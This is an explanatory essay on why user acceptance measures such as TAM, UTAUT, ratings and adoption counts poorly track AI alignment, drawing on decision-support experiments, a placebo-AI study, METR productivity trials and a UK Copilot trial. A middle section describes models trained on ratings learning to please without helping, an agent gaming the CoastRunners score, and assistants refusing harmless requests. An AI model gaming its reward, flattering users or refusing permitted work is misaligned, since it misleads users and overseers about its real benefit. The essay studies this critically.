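# User Acceptance as a Misleading Measure of AI Alignment

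## What acceptance measures record and what alignment requires

User acceptance is people's willingness to adopt a computer system and keep using it. It became a popular research topic in the 1980s, when companies were buying office software that many of their managers and professionals then did not use. AI alignment, a newer subject, concerns whether an AI system's behaviour serves the considered interests and values of its users without wronging anyone else. Both subjects apply to AI assistants such as chatbots, coding tools and programs that advise doctors. Developers and buyers often judge these assistants by measures of acceptance, such as how many people use them, whether those people return and how they rate the answers.

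A high rating is some evidence that a system helped. The strength of that evidence depends on what the rater could know. It also depends on how the developer uses the ratings, because training the next model to earn high ratings changes what a high rating means.

### The Technology Acceptance Model

Most academic work on acceptance descends from the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), which Fred Davis set out as a doctoral student at MIT. Davis (1985), in *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, started from the work of the psychologist Martin Fishbein, who had modelled a person's attitude to an action as a sum over its expected consequences:

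A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

Each b is the probability the person assigns to a consequence, and each e is how good or bad the person thinks that consequence would be. Both are opinions, so an accountant who feels sure that a new spreadsheet will halve the time a budget takes, and who would welcome that, has a favourable attitude even if the budget takes as long as before.

Fishbein's formula allows any number of beliefs, and TAM uses two. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes that a system improves their performance. Perceived ease of use is how far they believe that using it takes no effort. These beliefs shape the intention to use the system (behavioural intention), which leads to use. People also tend to think a system more useful if they expect it to be easy to use, as Marikyan and Papagiannidis note in *Technology Acceptance Model* (2023), so perceived ease of use affects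 intention both directly and through perceived usefulness.

Davis introduced the questionnaire in 1989 in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. Davis complained that most of the subjective measures then in use had not been validated, and built new scales for perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. People rate on a seven-point scale how much they agree with statements such as "Using the system would improve my job performance" and "Learning to operate the system would be easy for me".

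Davis wanted to predict whether people would use a system, because a company that commissions one commits money before it knows whether staff will use it. Prototype tests at the time measured how well people performed with a design, but not whether they would choose to use it. Davis's thesis proposed showing prospective users a prototype, or even a videotape of one, and predicting uptake from their answers. Davis acknowledged that this left out performance. Better performance was the reason to buy software, but an unused system could not deliver it, so the thesis dealt with design and use, "leaving the use-performance issue aside for the moment". That was a sensible choice, and Davis later ran experiments in which users misjudged whether their software helped, but the TAM scales were not designed to show that a system works.

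Acceptance measures predict use only moderately well. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, followed 107 users who had received a one-hour introduction to a system. Their stated intentions at that point correlated 0.35 with their use of the system 14 weeks later. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in use that goes with variation in intention, which was about 12 per cent. By the end of the 14 weeks the correlation had risen to 0.63, or about 40 per cent of the variation, though people were by then partly describing a habit they already had. A manager who surveys staff straight after a product demonstration is relying on something like the lower figure.

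The main successor to TAM is the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT, which Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, assembled from TAM and seven rival models. It has four determinants:

- Performance expectancy: how far a person believes that the system will help them do better at their job.
- Effort expectancy: how easy the system is to use, again in the person's own opinion.
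- Social influence: how far a person perceives that people who matter to them think they should use it.
- Facilitating conditions: how far a person believes that the organisation and its equipment will support them in using it.

Facilitating conditions act on use directly, and the other three act through intention. UTAUT accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in people's intentions. In the four organisations that supplied the original data, intention and people's sense of control over using the system together accounted for only 35 to 39 per cent of the variation in actual use. Social influence mattered only where management had made use compulsory, and its effect faded as people gained experience. Usage logs do not distinguish compulsory use from voluntary use. Venkatesh and colleagues recommended future research on what use did for the organisation, a question Davis had set aside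 eighteen years earlier.

In *Are Technology Acceptance Models still fit for purpose?*, O'Dea, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observe that many later studies measure people's intention to use a technology but not their actual use, and that nearly all rely on self-reports. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (1996) compared logged with self-reported use of an electronic mail system and concluded that self-reports may be a poor substitute for logged use.

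AI strains these models further. *Why Artificial Intelligence Challenges the Foundations of Technology Acceptance Models*, a review that drew on 12,048 publications from 1985 to 2025, found that nearly 70 per cent of studies still relied on TAM and UTAUT, even though AI systems learn, adapt and take part in decisions in ways that the software of the 1980s did not. This difference affects what users can report. Someone who types a letter in a word processor can see the result, but people often ask an AI assistant a legal question because they lack legal knowledge, so they may be unable to tell a good answer from a fluent bad one. Some of the people whom an AI system affects most, such as job applicants whose forms it sorts, never decide whether to use it.

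### Ratings, experiments and counts

Companies that run AI products rarely send out TAM questionnaires. They have quicker instruments, and each picks up something slightly different.

A satisfaction score averages people's ratings of a product after a session or over a longer period. One common ten-item usability questionnaire includes the statement "I think that I would like to use this system frequently" and asks people to rate how confident they felt. These scores are good for finding confusing menus. But confidence is a fact about the user, and a system that gives wrong answers in a reassuring tone can raise it.

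Thumbs ratings are finer-grained because each applies to a single reply, so the developer learns which answers pleased or annoyed users. Most people don't rate replies, and those who do are not a random sample. They also rate within seconds or minutes, before they have sent the email the AI drafted or taken its advice.

An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their behaviour or ratings. Because the assignment is random, any clear difference between the groups is an effect of the change, so A/B tests support causal claims better than any other acceptance measure. However, they measure only the outcome the company chose to count. If that was return visits over two weeks, the test can show that a friendlier tone brings people back, but not whether coming back was good for them.

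Adoption metrics count use, such as active users, retention (the share of people still using a product after a set time), licences, and hospital installations. They record behaviour that takes time or money, and politeness inflates them less than it inflates survey results. But they don't show clearly whose behaviour it was. A purchasing department may sign the licence, and an employee may open the program because a manager checks, so a large count can include very few free choices by people who knew what they were getting.

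### What an assistant could be aligned with

Judging whether these measures track alignment requires first settling what the assistant should align with. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six candidates. The first two columns below follow his definitions, and the third compares acceptance measures with them.

| Target | The system does what… | What acceptance measures show about it |
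|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user tells it to do | A good deal, if the user can see the result |
| Intentions | the user meant | A good deal, on the same condition |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Nearly everything: choices and repeat use are that behaviour |
| Ideal preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | Something, to the extent that the user is already informed |
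| Interests | is best for the user, objectively speaking | Little without a separate measure of outcomes |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Little, since other people's claims go uncounted |

An adoption metric comes close to measuring revealed preferences directly. Defenders of such metrics can fairly point out that behaviour is observable, that economists have long worked with it, and that the alternative is for somebody else to decide what users ought to want. Gabriel accepts the first two points but still finds revealed preferences inadequate, for three reasons. First, people prefer things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future steeply. Second, they have preferences about how other people live, some of them malicious. Third, preferences adapt to circumstances, so that someone with few opportunities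 learns to want less than they are due. Discussions of ratings give this third problem too little attention. A person who has never had access to a good doctor or tutor may sincerely give a mediocre chatbot full marks because it is better than what they had.

Many different sets of goals would produce the same observed behaviour, so nobody can infer a person's goals from their clicks without assumptions about how rational that person is. Behaviour also covers only the situations people meet. Emergencies are rare, and a million ordinary conversations may contain almost no information about what users would want from an assistant in an emergency.

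The targets lower in the table also have problems. To work with ideal preferences, a developer must correct the preferences it observes, and someone has to choose the correction. Even a rational, well-informed person can be self-destructive. An assistant that pursues people's interests despite their objections is meddling. Values may be the hardest to define. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition is too vague to put into practice, and proposes treating values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental", which researchers could ask people about. Thumbs-up ratings are appealing partly because developers can collect them without a theory of this kind.

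The definition of alignment given at the start, serving users' considered interests and values without wronging others, is in the lower half of the table. It still takes the user's own judgement into account. Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, hold that an assistant is aligned with a user if it benefits them when they ask it to and in the way they expect. On that account, alignment requires both consent and benefit. An assistant that people reject for good reasons has failed them even if it would have improved their lives, and one that they accept but don't benefit from is not aligned either.

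The same chapter describes alignment as a relationship among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. It counts a system as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. Ratings come only from the user. They are quite good at detecting an assistant that sacrifices the user to society, for instance by refusing harmless requests, because the refused user is annoyed and can give a low rating. They are bad at detecting an assistant that sacrifices society to the user, because a user who gets help dominating or deceiving other people has every reason to be satisfied. Ratings can also miss failures that benefit nobody, such as a slow loss of the user's own skills, because the user may enjoy every session.

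The problem between users and developers is one of incentives. Gabriel and Keeling think it quite possible that assistants will "overoptimise for user preferences to create a winning product" while doing much less for well-being than they could. They also think the opposite could happen, with a system that is aligned with its users' values, for example through strong privacy protection, but is not commercially viable. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers whose users come to depend on an assistant plausibly owe them a trustee's duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Clients need these duties largely because they cannot easily judge a trustee's work, and the same difficulty would make users' satisfaction scores less reliable as a measure of how well an assistant serves them.

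### When the measure becomes the goal

So far a rating has been something a developer reads. In modern AI development it is often also something a developer trains on. In outline, the method works like this. The developer has a model produce two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such picks the developer trains a second model, the preference model, to give any answer a score r. A standard formula puts the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

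1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so that equal scores mean even odds and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. The score is the reward signal, the number that training pushes up. Whether an answer is true affects it only so far as the people making the picks noticed.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines annotators' latitude to decide which answer is "better" when the developer's principles conflict or are unclear, and argues that current methods give them far too much of it with too little scrutiny. An annotator who cares most about reducing a patient's anxiety will pick a different medical answer from one who ranks other principles higher, and the preference model learns from whatever they pick. Gabriel and Keeling add that raters may be quite unlike the people who use the model, and that pooling their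 votes favours the majority among raters.

Training on a score is subject to Goodhart's law, the principle, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good one once people start to steer by it. A user rating is a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one that matters. While nobody optimises for ratings, the answers that please users may mostly be the ones that help them. A training process that searches hard for high ratings will also find answers that please without helping. Gabriel describes an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The agent found that it could collect points by going round in circles, and it never finished the race. He concludes that even a proxy that is almost right can have an optimum that is disastrous by the true standard.

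### Calibration and appropriate reliance

Besides a pleasant answer, a user also needs an assistant to be well calibrated, meaning that the confidence or risk it states matches how often its claims prove true or the event occurs. If a well-calibrated system says it is 80 per cent sure of each of a hundred claims, about eighty of them are correct. A system can be inaccurate and still well calibrated if it signals its doubts, and users can take those doubts into account. Checking calibration requires a record of what turned out to be true, and satisfaction scores contain no such record.

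Appropriate reliance means that a person relies on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One user accepts exactly those 80 and rejects the rest. Another also accepts 80 but chooses them without regard to quality, so on average this user accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and rejects 16 right ones. A log of accepted answers shows 80 for both users. The second user might well report higher satisfaction, having spent no time checking.

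### Acceptance and alignment set against each other

Acceptance and alignment are both matters of degree, but treating each as yes or no is enough to show how they can differ. People sometimes turn down systems that would serve them. In *Making The Horse Drink*, an account from the University of Arkansas, Davis remarks that even effective systems can fail to win acceptance if users cannot connect gains in their work to the system. People also accept systems that serve them badly. This error is more dangerous for anyone who judges AI by its popularity, because high acceptance figures give them no reason to check further. An acceptance measure determines a system's row in the table below, but determining its column requires an independent measurement of what the system did, such as a timed task, a patient's outcome or an expert's check of the answers.

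| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | People use the system and it serves them without wronging others. | People like or use the system while it leaves them, or someone else, worse off. |
| **Rejected** | The system would serve people, but they cannot see the benefit, find it awkward or lack support. | People notice that the system fails them and stop using it. |

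## Planning software that users believed in and that did not help them

Perceived usefulness is the belief at the centre of TAM. To test whether it is accurate, a researcher has to compare how well people work with a system and without it. Davis did not do this in his 1989 paper, but he warned there that perceived usefulness is a subjective appraisal which need not match reality, and cited several earlier studies in which perceived and actual performance differed. People might ignore a system that would have helped them, or overrate the benefits of a dysfunctional one and adopt it. Davis wanted to know why such beliefs were so often wrong, and in the following years he ran experiments on the question with Jeffrey Kottemann, another business computing researcher.

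### What-if analysis

They studied what-if analysis, one of the most popular uses of planning software. The user enters a possible decision and some assumptions, and the program calculates the result. A factory planner might enter a workforce of 80 and a forecast of next month's orders, see the predicted cost, then try 90 workers to see whether the cost falls. Any spreadsheet can do this. The user still has to think of the plans worth trying and decide when to stop, and a wrong forecast makes every predicted cost wrong.

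*Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* (Davis, Kottemann and colleagues, 1996) summarises two experiments on simulated production planning that Davis and Kottemann reported in 1994. In the first, what-if analysis made no significant difference to the quality of decisions compared with unaided planning, but users judged it significantly more effective. They also took significantly longer with it. The second experiment offered people a simple but powerful formula for making the same decisions, and they saw no significant difference in effectiveness between the formula and what-if analysis. This second mistake may do more harm in practice, because people who see no reason to prefer a better tool go on making worse decisions, whereas overrating a harmless tool only loses them a little time.

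Davis and Kottemann's explanation was the illusion of control, a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer. Langer found in the 1970s that people expect too much success in matters of chance when the situation has features they associate with skill, such as active involvement. In a game of skill, a person who does more usually has more influence over the result, and people carry that expectation over to situations where it doesn't hold. What-if analysis requires the user to type in every scenario, and this activity feels like control over events that depend partly on luck.

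Davis and colleagues considered a second explanation, that the software makes success easier to imagine. A planner who has looked at thirty simulated futures has seen several good ones, and people tend to think an event is more likely if they can picture it easily. To separate the two explanations, they proposed an experiment in which some people would type in scenarios without seeing the results, and others would see the results without typing. The distinction matters to designers because automating data entry should reduce overconfidence only if typing causes it.

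The illusion of control also affects satisfaction ratings. *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control* (1998) found that users with higher expectations of success were more satisfied, in a better mood and less inclined to think further before making their final decision. But the differences in expectation that came from sources of the illusion were not associated with differences in decision quality. A satisfaction survey of those users would have reflected their optimism.

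*The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence* tested a what-if tool on subjects who managed a company's liquid assets over 24 periods and reported their confidence eight times. Half the subjects could use the tool. Unlike in some other experiments, the tool did not inflate confidence in general, and the two groups did not differ significantly in confidence or performance. But the best and worst performers with the tool were both significantly more confident than their counterparts without it. The extra confidence did little harm to the best performers, but the tool seems to have made the worst performers trust their decisions more, though they had the least reason to.

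### An AI assistant that did nothing

These experiments used spreadsheets and formulas, so they leave open whether better software would remove the problem. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested how far the mere description of an AI system affects people's judgement of it. The AI assistant they described did not exist. It served as a placebo, like the sugar pill that some patients receive in a medical trial so that researchers can find out how much of their improvement comes from expecting to improve.

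Participants had 45 seconds to unscramble each English word. In the first experiment, researchers told one group that the program would give them easier puzzles after wrong answers and harder ones after right answers. They told another group that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam, estimate their stress, and choose puzzles accordingly. A third group knew it would get no help. In fact, everyone received the same twenty puzzles in random order.

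The analysis covered 255 people. Those who believed in the error-based assistant had higher expectations of their own performance than the group without help, and afterwards they still rated their performance higher. The webcam story did not raise either rating significantly. On average, the error-based group solved 71.1 per cent of the puzzles, the webcam group 67.6 per cent and the group without help 70.6 per cent. None of these differences was significant.

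The plainer story worked better, which is a little surprising because it was the one people could check. Anyone who watched for an easier word after each mistake could have noticed that easier words did not reliably follow. Kosch and colleagues suggest confirmation bias, in which users see an easy word that happens to follow an error as proof that the assistant is working and overlook a hard one.

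The two groups with imaginary assistants also filled in acceptance scales, some of them adapted from UTAUT. Performance expectancy, UTAUT's version of perceived usefulness, could range from 4 to 28. The error-based assistant averaged 14.8, significantly higher than the webcam assistant's 12.2. Both averages fall below the scale's midpoint of 16, so people were not very enthusiastic. Still, a company using the questionnaire to choose between the two products would have clearly favored the error-based assistant, even though neither product did anything.

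In the second experiment, Kosch and colleagues had each person attempt 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They also added a short session in which participants "calibrated" the AI. This time the webcam story did raise expectations. The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without, but they solved about 24 either way (61.2 and 60.8 per cent). Ratings fell by more than a point on a seven-point scale once people had tried the task, but they fell about equally for both conditions, so people still rated the condition with the imaginary AI higher. The data were 7.7 times more probable if the AI story had no effect on performance than if it had one, which is evidence that the effect was absent and not just that the study was too small to find it.

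The more a person expected the AI to help, the better they tended to do with it than without it (a correlation of 0.28). Belief may have helped some people concentrate, but the experimenters did not control how strongly each person believed, so the correlation could equally have come from something else about those people. Across the whole group, what people were told about the AI led to no measurable improvement.

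In the first experiment, participants who rated their own performance higher tended to have solved more puzzles (a correlation of 0.40), but they misjudged how much the assistant had contributed. To judge that, people have to know how they would have done alone, and few users of a product ever find out. Solving word puzzles in a 15-minute online study is very different from working with a real assistant for a year, and experienced users may well be harder to fool. But evaluations of new interfaces seldom test for the effect. When Kosch and colleagues searched the literature on human-computer interaction, they found only four studies that had used a sham system as a control.

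### Six scales and one attitude

If a description can raise scores for usefulness, it may also raise the other scores on an acceptance questionnaire. TAM and its successors treat usefulness, ease of use and enjoyment as separate beliefs. Developers can use the scores to learn, for example, that people find a tool useful but awkward only if respondents also separate these beliefs when they answer.

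In *AI-Automation Tooling in Computer Engineering Education*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 103 computer engineering students in Thailand after a workshop of about two hours on n8n, a program for building automated workflows that can include AI agents. The questionnaire had two statements for each of six constructs: performance expectancy, effort expectancy, intention to use, confidence in one's own ability, enjoyment and output quality. Average scores ranged from 4.00 to 4.28 out of 5. The students' rating of output quality was the second highest, at 4.16, but nobody had scored the output itself.

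Pyae then checked whether the six constructs were distinct, using factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many answers. Each of the twelve statements contributes one unit of variance. The first factor accounted for 8.77 of the twelve units, or 73.1 per cent, and the second for 0.73, less than a single statement contributes. If students had held six separate opinions, several factors would each have accounted for a sizeable part. Knowing whether a student liked the tool in general would predict most of their other answers fairly well.

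One interpretation is that the students had a single overall attitude. After two hours with an unfamiliar tool, they may not have had enough experience to judge its accuracy separately from the workshop. Pyae's other interpretation is common-method bias, in which answers resemble each other because the same person gave them on the same form in one sitting. People who tick "agree" all the way down a page produce a strong single factor without having any particular attitude, and this form had no negatively worded statements to expose the habit. A common rule of thumb is that a first factor explaining more than 50 per cent of the variance is a warning sign. Pyae concedes that the analysis cannot distinguish between the two interpretations, and treats the correlations between constructs as upper limits.

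On either interpretation, the output quality score can't be treated as a separate finding about output. Output quality and enjoyment had the strongest correlation of any two constructs, at 0.77, so students who enjoyed the tool more also tended to think its results more accurate. This doesn't show that the results were poor, because a factor analysis describes how respondents differ from one another, and a tool that worked well could have produced the same pattern. Two of the thirteen students who wrote a substantive comment complained about reliability, one of whom called the tool "too inconsistent". Pyae still favours teaching with such tools, but wants students to see them fail as well as succeed, and wants follow-up studies that compare stated intentions with usage logs.

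### Good advice that users did not recognise

Davis's 1989 warning also covered the opposite error, for which the evidence is at least as good. *How and Why Decision Models Influence Marketing Resource Allocations* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment in which 112 MBA students worked in pairs on two real business problems. One was to choose 20 of 88 ABB Electric customers to target with extra marketing. The other was to set the size of the sales force at Syntex, a drug company, and divide it among seven products. Every pair had the same data in a spreadsheet, and some also had the decision model that had helped the company in real life. The researchers then estimated the revenue or profit each plan would have brought, using formulas based on what had happened at the two firms.

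| | ABB Electric | Syntex |
|---|---|---|
| What the model gave users | Each customer's probability of buying from each supplier | A recommended plan and its predicted profit |
| Estimated results | Better with the model | Better with the model |
| Perceived usefulness of the software | No significant difference | Higher with the model |
| Satisfaction with the decision | No significant difference | Higher with the model |
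| Experts' ratings of the plan | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

The scoring favoured the models somewhat, since the Syntex model searched for plans that did well on the same formula the researchers used to score them. But the company's performance over three years had closely matched that formula, so the models' advantage was probably real. Students noticed it only where the software displayed a predicted profit. This is reassuring about Syntex, but what-if software also displays predicted results, and those impressed Davis and Kottemann's subjects even though they had gained nothing.

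Lilien and colleagues also asked three senior professors of marketing and management science to grade the plans without knowing who had used a model. The professors could not tell the two groups' plans apart. The best predictor of a high grade was the length of the written justification, which had little to do with how good the plan was. Asking experts instead of users doesn't solve the problem if the experts also see only the recommendation and the argument for it.

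In some studies, users rated the better aids lower. Althuizen, Reichel and Wierenga (2012), in *Help that is not recognized*, found evidence in earlier research that the link between users' evaluations and their performance is often weak and sometimes negative. They also ran two experiments, which they describe for managers in *The harmful neglect of decision support systems* (2013). People had to come up with creative ideas in response to a business problem in one experiment and a creative marketing campaign in the other. Better performance did not go with better ratings of the software in either experiment, and some of the correlations were significantly negative. A firm that relied on its users' ratings could therefore have kept aids that didn't work and dropped ones that did.

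A possible reason is that good advice often contradicts what the user already thinks. Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2006), in *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems*, start from the manager's own idea of how the market works, which may differ from the one built into the software. A manager who believes that big customers matter most will feel uneasy and uncertain when the software recommends small ones, and will rate it lower as a result. If the manager is wrong, software that made the same mistake would cause no such unease. If this explanation is right, ratings are least reliable when the user is wrong, which is when good software can help most.

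Kayande and colleagues tested a remedy on a direct-marketing problem. Their software told users how much better they could do and how to correct their thinking. With both kinds of feedback, users changed their ideas substantially and rated the system higher. Either kind alone had only a marginal effect. So ratings can become better informed, but only if the software teaches people why its advice is good, and someone must first establish by other means that it is good.

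Althuizen and colleagues propose the simpler approach of winning users over with the time an aid saves. People find time easier to judge than the quality of a decision, and users in the experiments rated an aid higher when it let them finish sooner. But software developers working with AI tools have since misjudged their own speed, so perceptions of time can mislead too.

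## Time saved by coding and office assistants, as reported and as measured

People who say that an AI assistant saved them an hour have to guess how long the task would have taken without it. Researchers can avoid the guess by allowing AI on a random selection of many tasks and comparing the average times with and without it. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran such a trial with programmers in early 2025 and also asked them how much time they thought AI had saved.

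### A randomised trial with experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had on average worked on theirs for five years. The trial had five steps:

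1. Each programmer listed real tasks on their project, such as bugs to fix, and split up any that would take more than about two hours.
2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
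4. They did the work, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and recorded the hours they had spent.
5. At the end of the study they estimated how much AI had changed their times.

Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin toss, AI could not make them look more productive by leading them to write longer code or to cut one job into several. Studies that count lines of code or submitted changes don't have this protection. The quantity of interest was

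S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so that −0.5 would mean AI halved the time. The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. After an adjustment for how hard the programmers had expected each task to be, S was 0.19. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
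| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before each task | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers could not tell what difference AI had made, even though they were fairly good at judging time in general. Their forecasts correlated about 0.6 with the time tasks actually took, both with AI and without, and the measured slowdown came from hours they had recorded themselves.

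Becker and colleagues labelled a sample of screen recordings by activity. With AI allowed, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle slightly more. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to get a fix out of the AI, then discarded the result and wrote the fix by hand. Prompting keeps a person busy, much as typing in scenarios did for the planners with an illusion of control, though the trial did not test that explanation. Some evidence suggests that the programmers' familiarity with their code also contributed to the slowdown, which was larger on the kinds of task they knew best and needed least help with.

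After the study, 69 per cent of the programmers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed fully explain this. Some programmers said that work with AI took less effort, which is a good reason to keep the tool for anyone who cares more about effort than time. Retention was therefore reasonable evidence that the programmers got something from Cursor, but poor evidence that it made them faster, which was the benefit they named when asked.

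The trial tests whether users know if a tool benefits them, which is one part of alignment. It does not test a system's aims, and nothing in it suggests the AI was working against the programmers. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to most software work or to later AI. The sixteen programmers were an unusual group because they knew their code very well, and much better tools have since replaced the ones they used.

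### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. These are the estimates that METR (2026) published:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
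|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign here means that tasks took less time. METR's phrase, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original group as "essentially unchanged", but it had changed from a slowdown to a speedup. On these figures, a task that took a returning programmer 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with the early-2025 tools and 82 with the later ones. Both newer intervals include zero, so those data are also compatible with no effect.

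METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The design requires them to do half their tasks without it, so a growing share refused to take part. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI.

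A made-up example shows how this biases the result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to two hours each and the other eight to nine hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24 per cent. If the programmer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the total for the remaining eight falls from 80 hours to 72, and the trial will show a saving of only 10 per cent.

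Other problems arose after the coin toss. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

METR concludes that its figures probably understate how much AI helped. This assumes that programmers were roughly right about which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial is a reason for caution about that. Still, programmers who mistake a small loss for a small gain are much less likely to mistake 20 hours for two. Acceptance itself was a larger problem and spoiled the measurement, because researchers struggle to find out what happens without a product when people will not give it up, whether or not it is worth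 using.

### Estimates for newer tools

METR has since tried methods that do not require anyone to work without AI. In early 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question (METR, 2026). One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week and truthfully report a very large speed-up, even though the project hardly needed one.

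METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. METR knew of no study besides its own first trial that had compared people's estimates with a field experiment on the same people and the same quantity. Hardly anyone has tested whether users of newer tools have become better judges of their own speed.

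METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, gave every participant the same task, making a program for training AI models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design prevented participants from holding back favourable tasks and didn't require anyone to give up AI, but it doesn't show how either model compares with working unaided.

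METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even so, the newer results make it very doubtful that the slowdown of early 2025 describes programmers' work today.

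### Microsoft 365 Copilot in the British civil service

Between September and December 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*). If their estimates are right, the total saving was about 8,700 hours a day, the working time of more than a thousand full-time staff. The government's report on the trial defined the tool's value as improvements in efficiency, task completion and user satisfaction, so satisfaction counted as a benefit in itself.

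The Department for Business and Trade (2025), one of the participating departments, analysed diaries from 300 of its roughly 1,000 licence holders in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*. Of these, 72 per cent were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, fewer than 1 per cent were dissatisfied, and almost a fifth did not answer. Microsoft's usage data suggest that Copilot played a more modest role in people's work, since the average licence holder used it 72 times in 63 working days, only slightly more than once a day.

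For each task, staff recorded how long it had taken with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it. The evaluators then counted the time as lost if someone had thrown the output away or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This correction reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of 0.5 hours. The remaining savings still depended on the guesses.

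To test the guesses, the department watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which were produced with Copilot. Each pair in the table gives the average with Copilot, then the average without it. The diary column gives the corrected saving for the most similar kind of task.

| Task | Saving reported in diaries | Minutes taken | Accuracy | Quality |
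|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 0.8 hours | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| PowerPoint slides | none | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 0.6 hours | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

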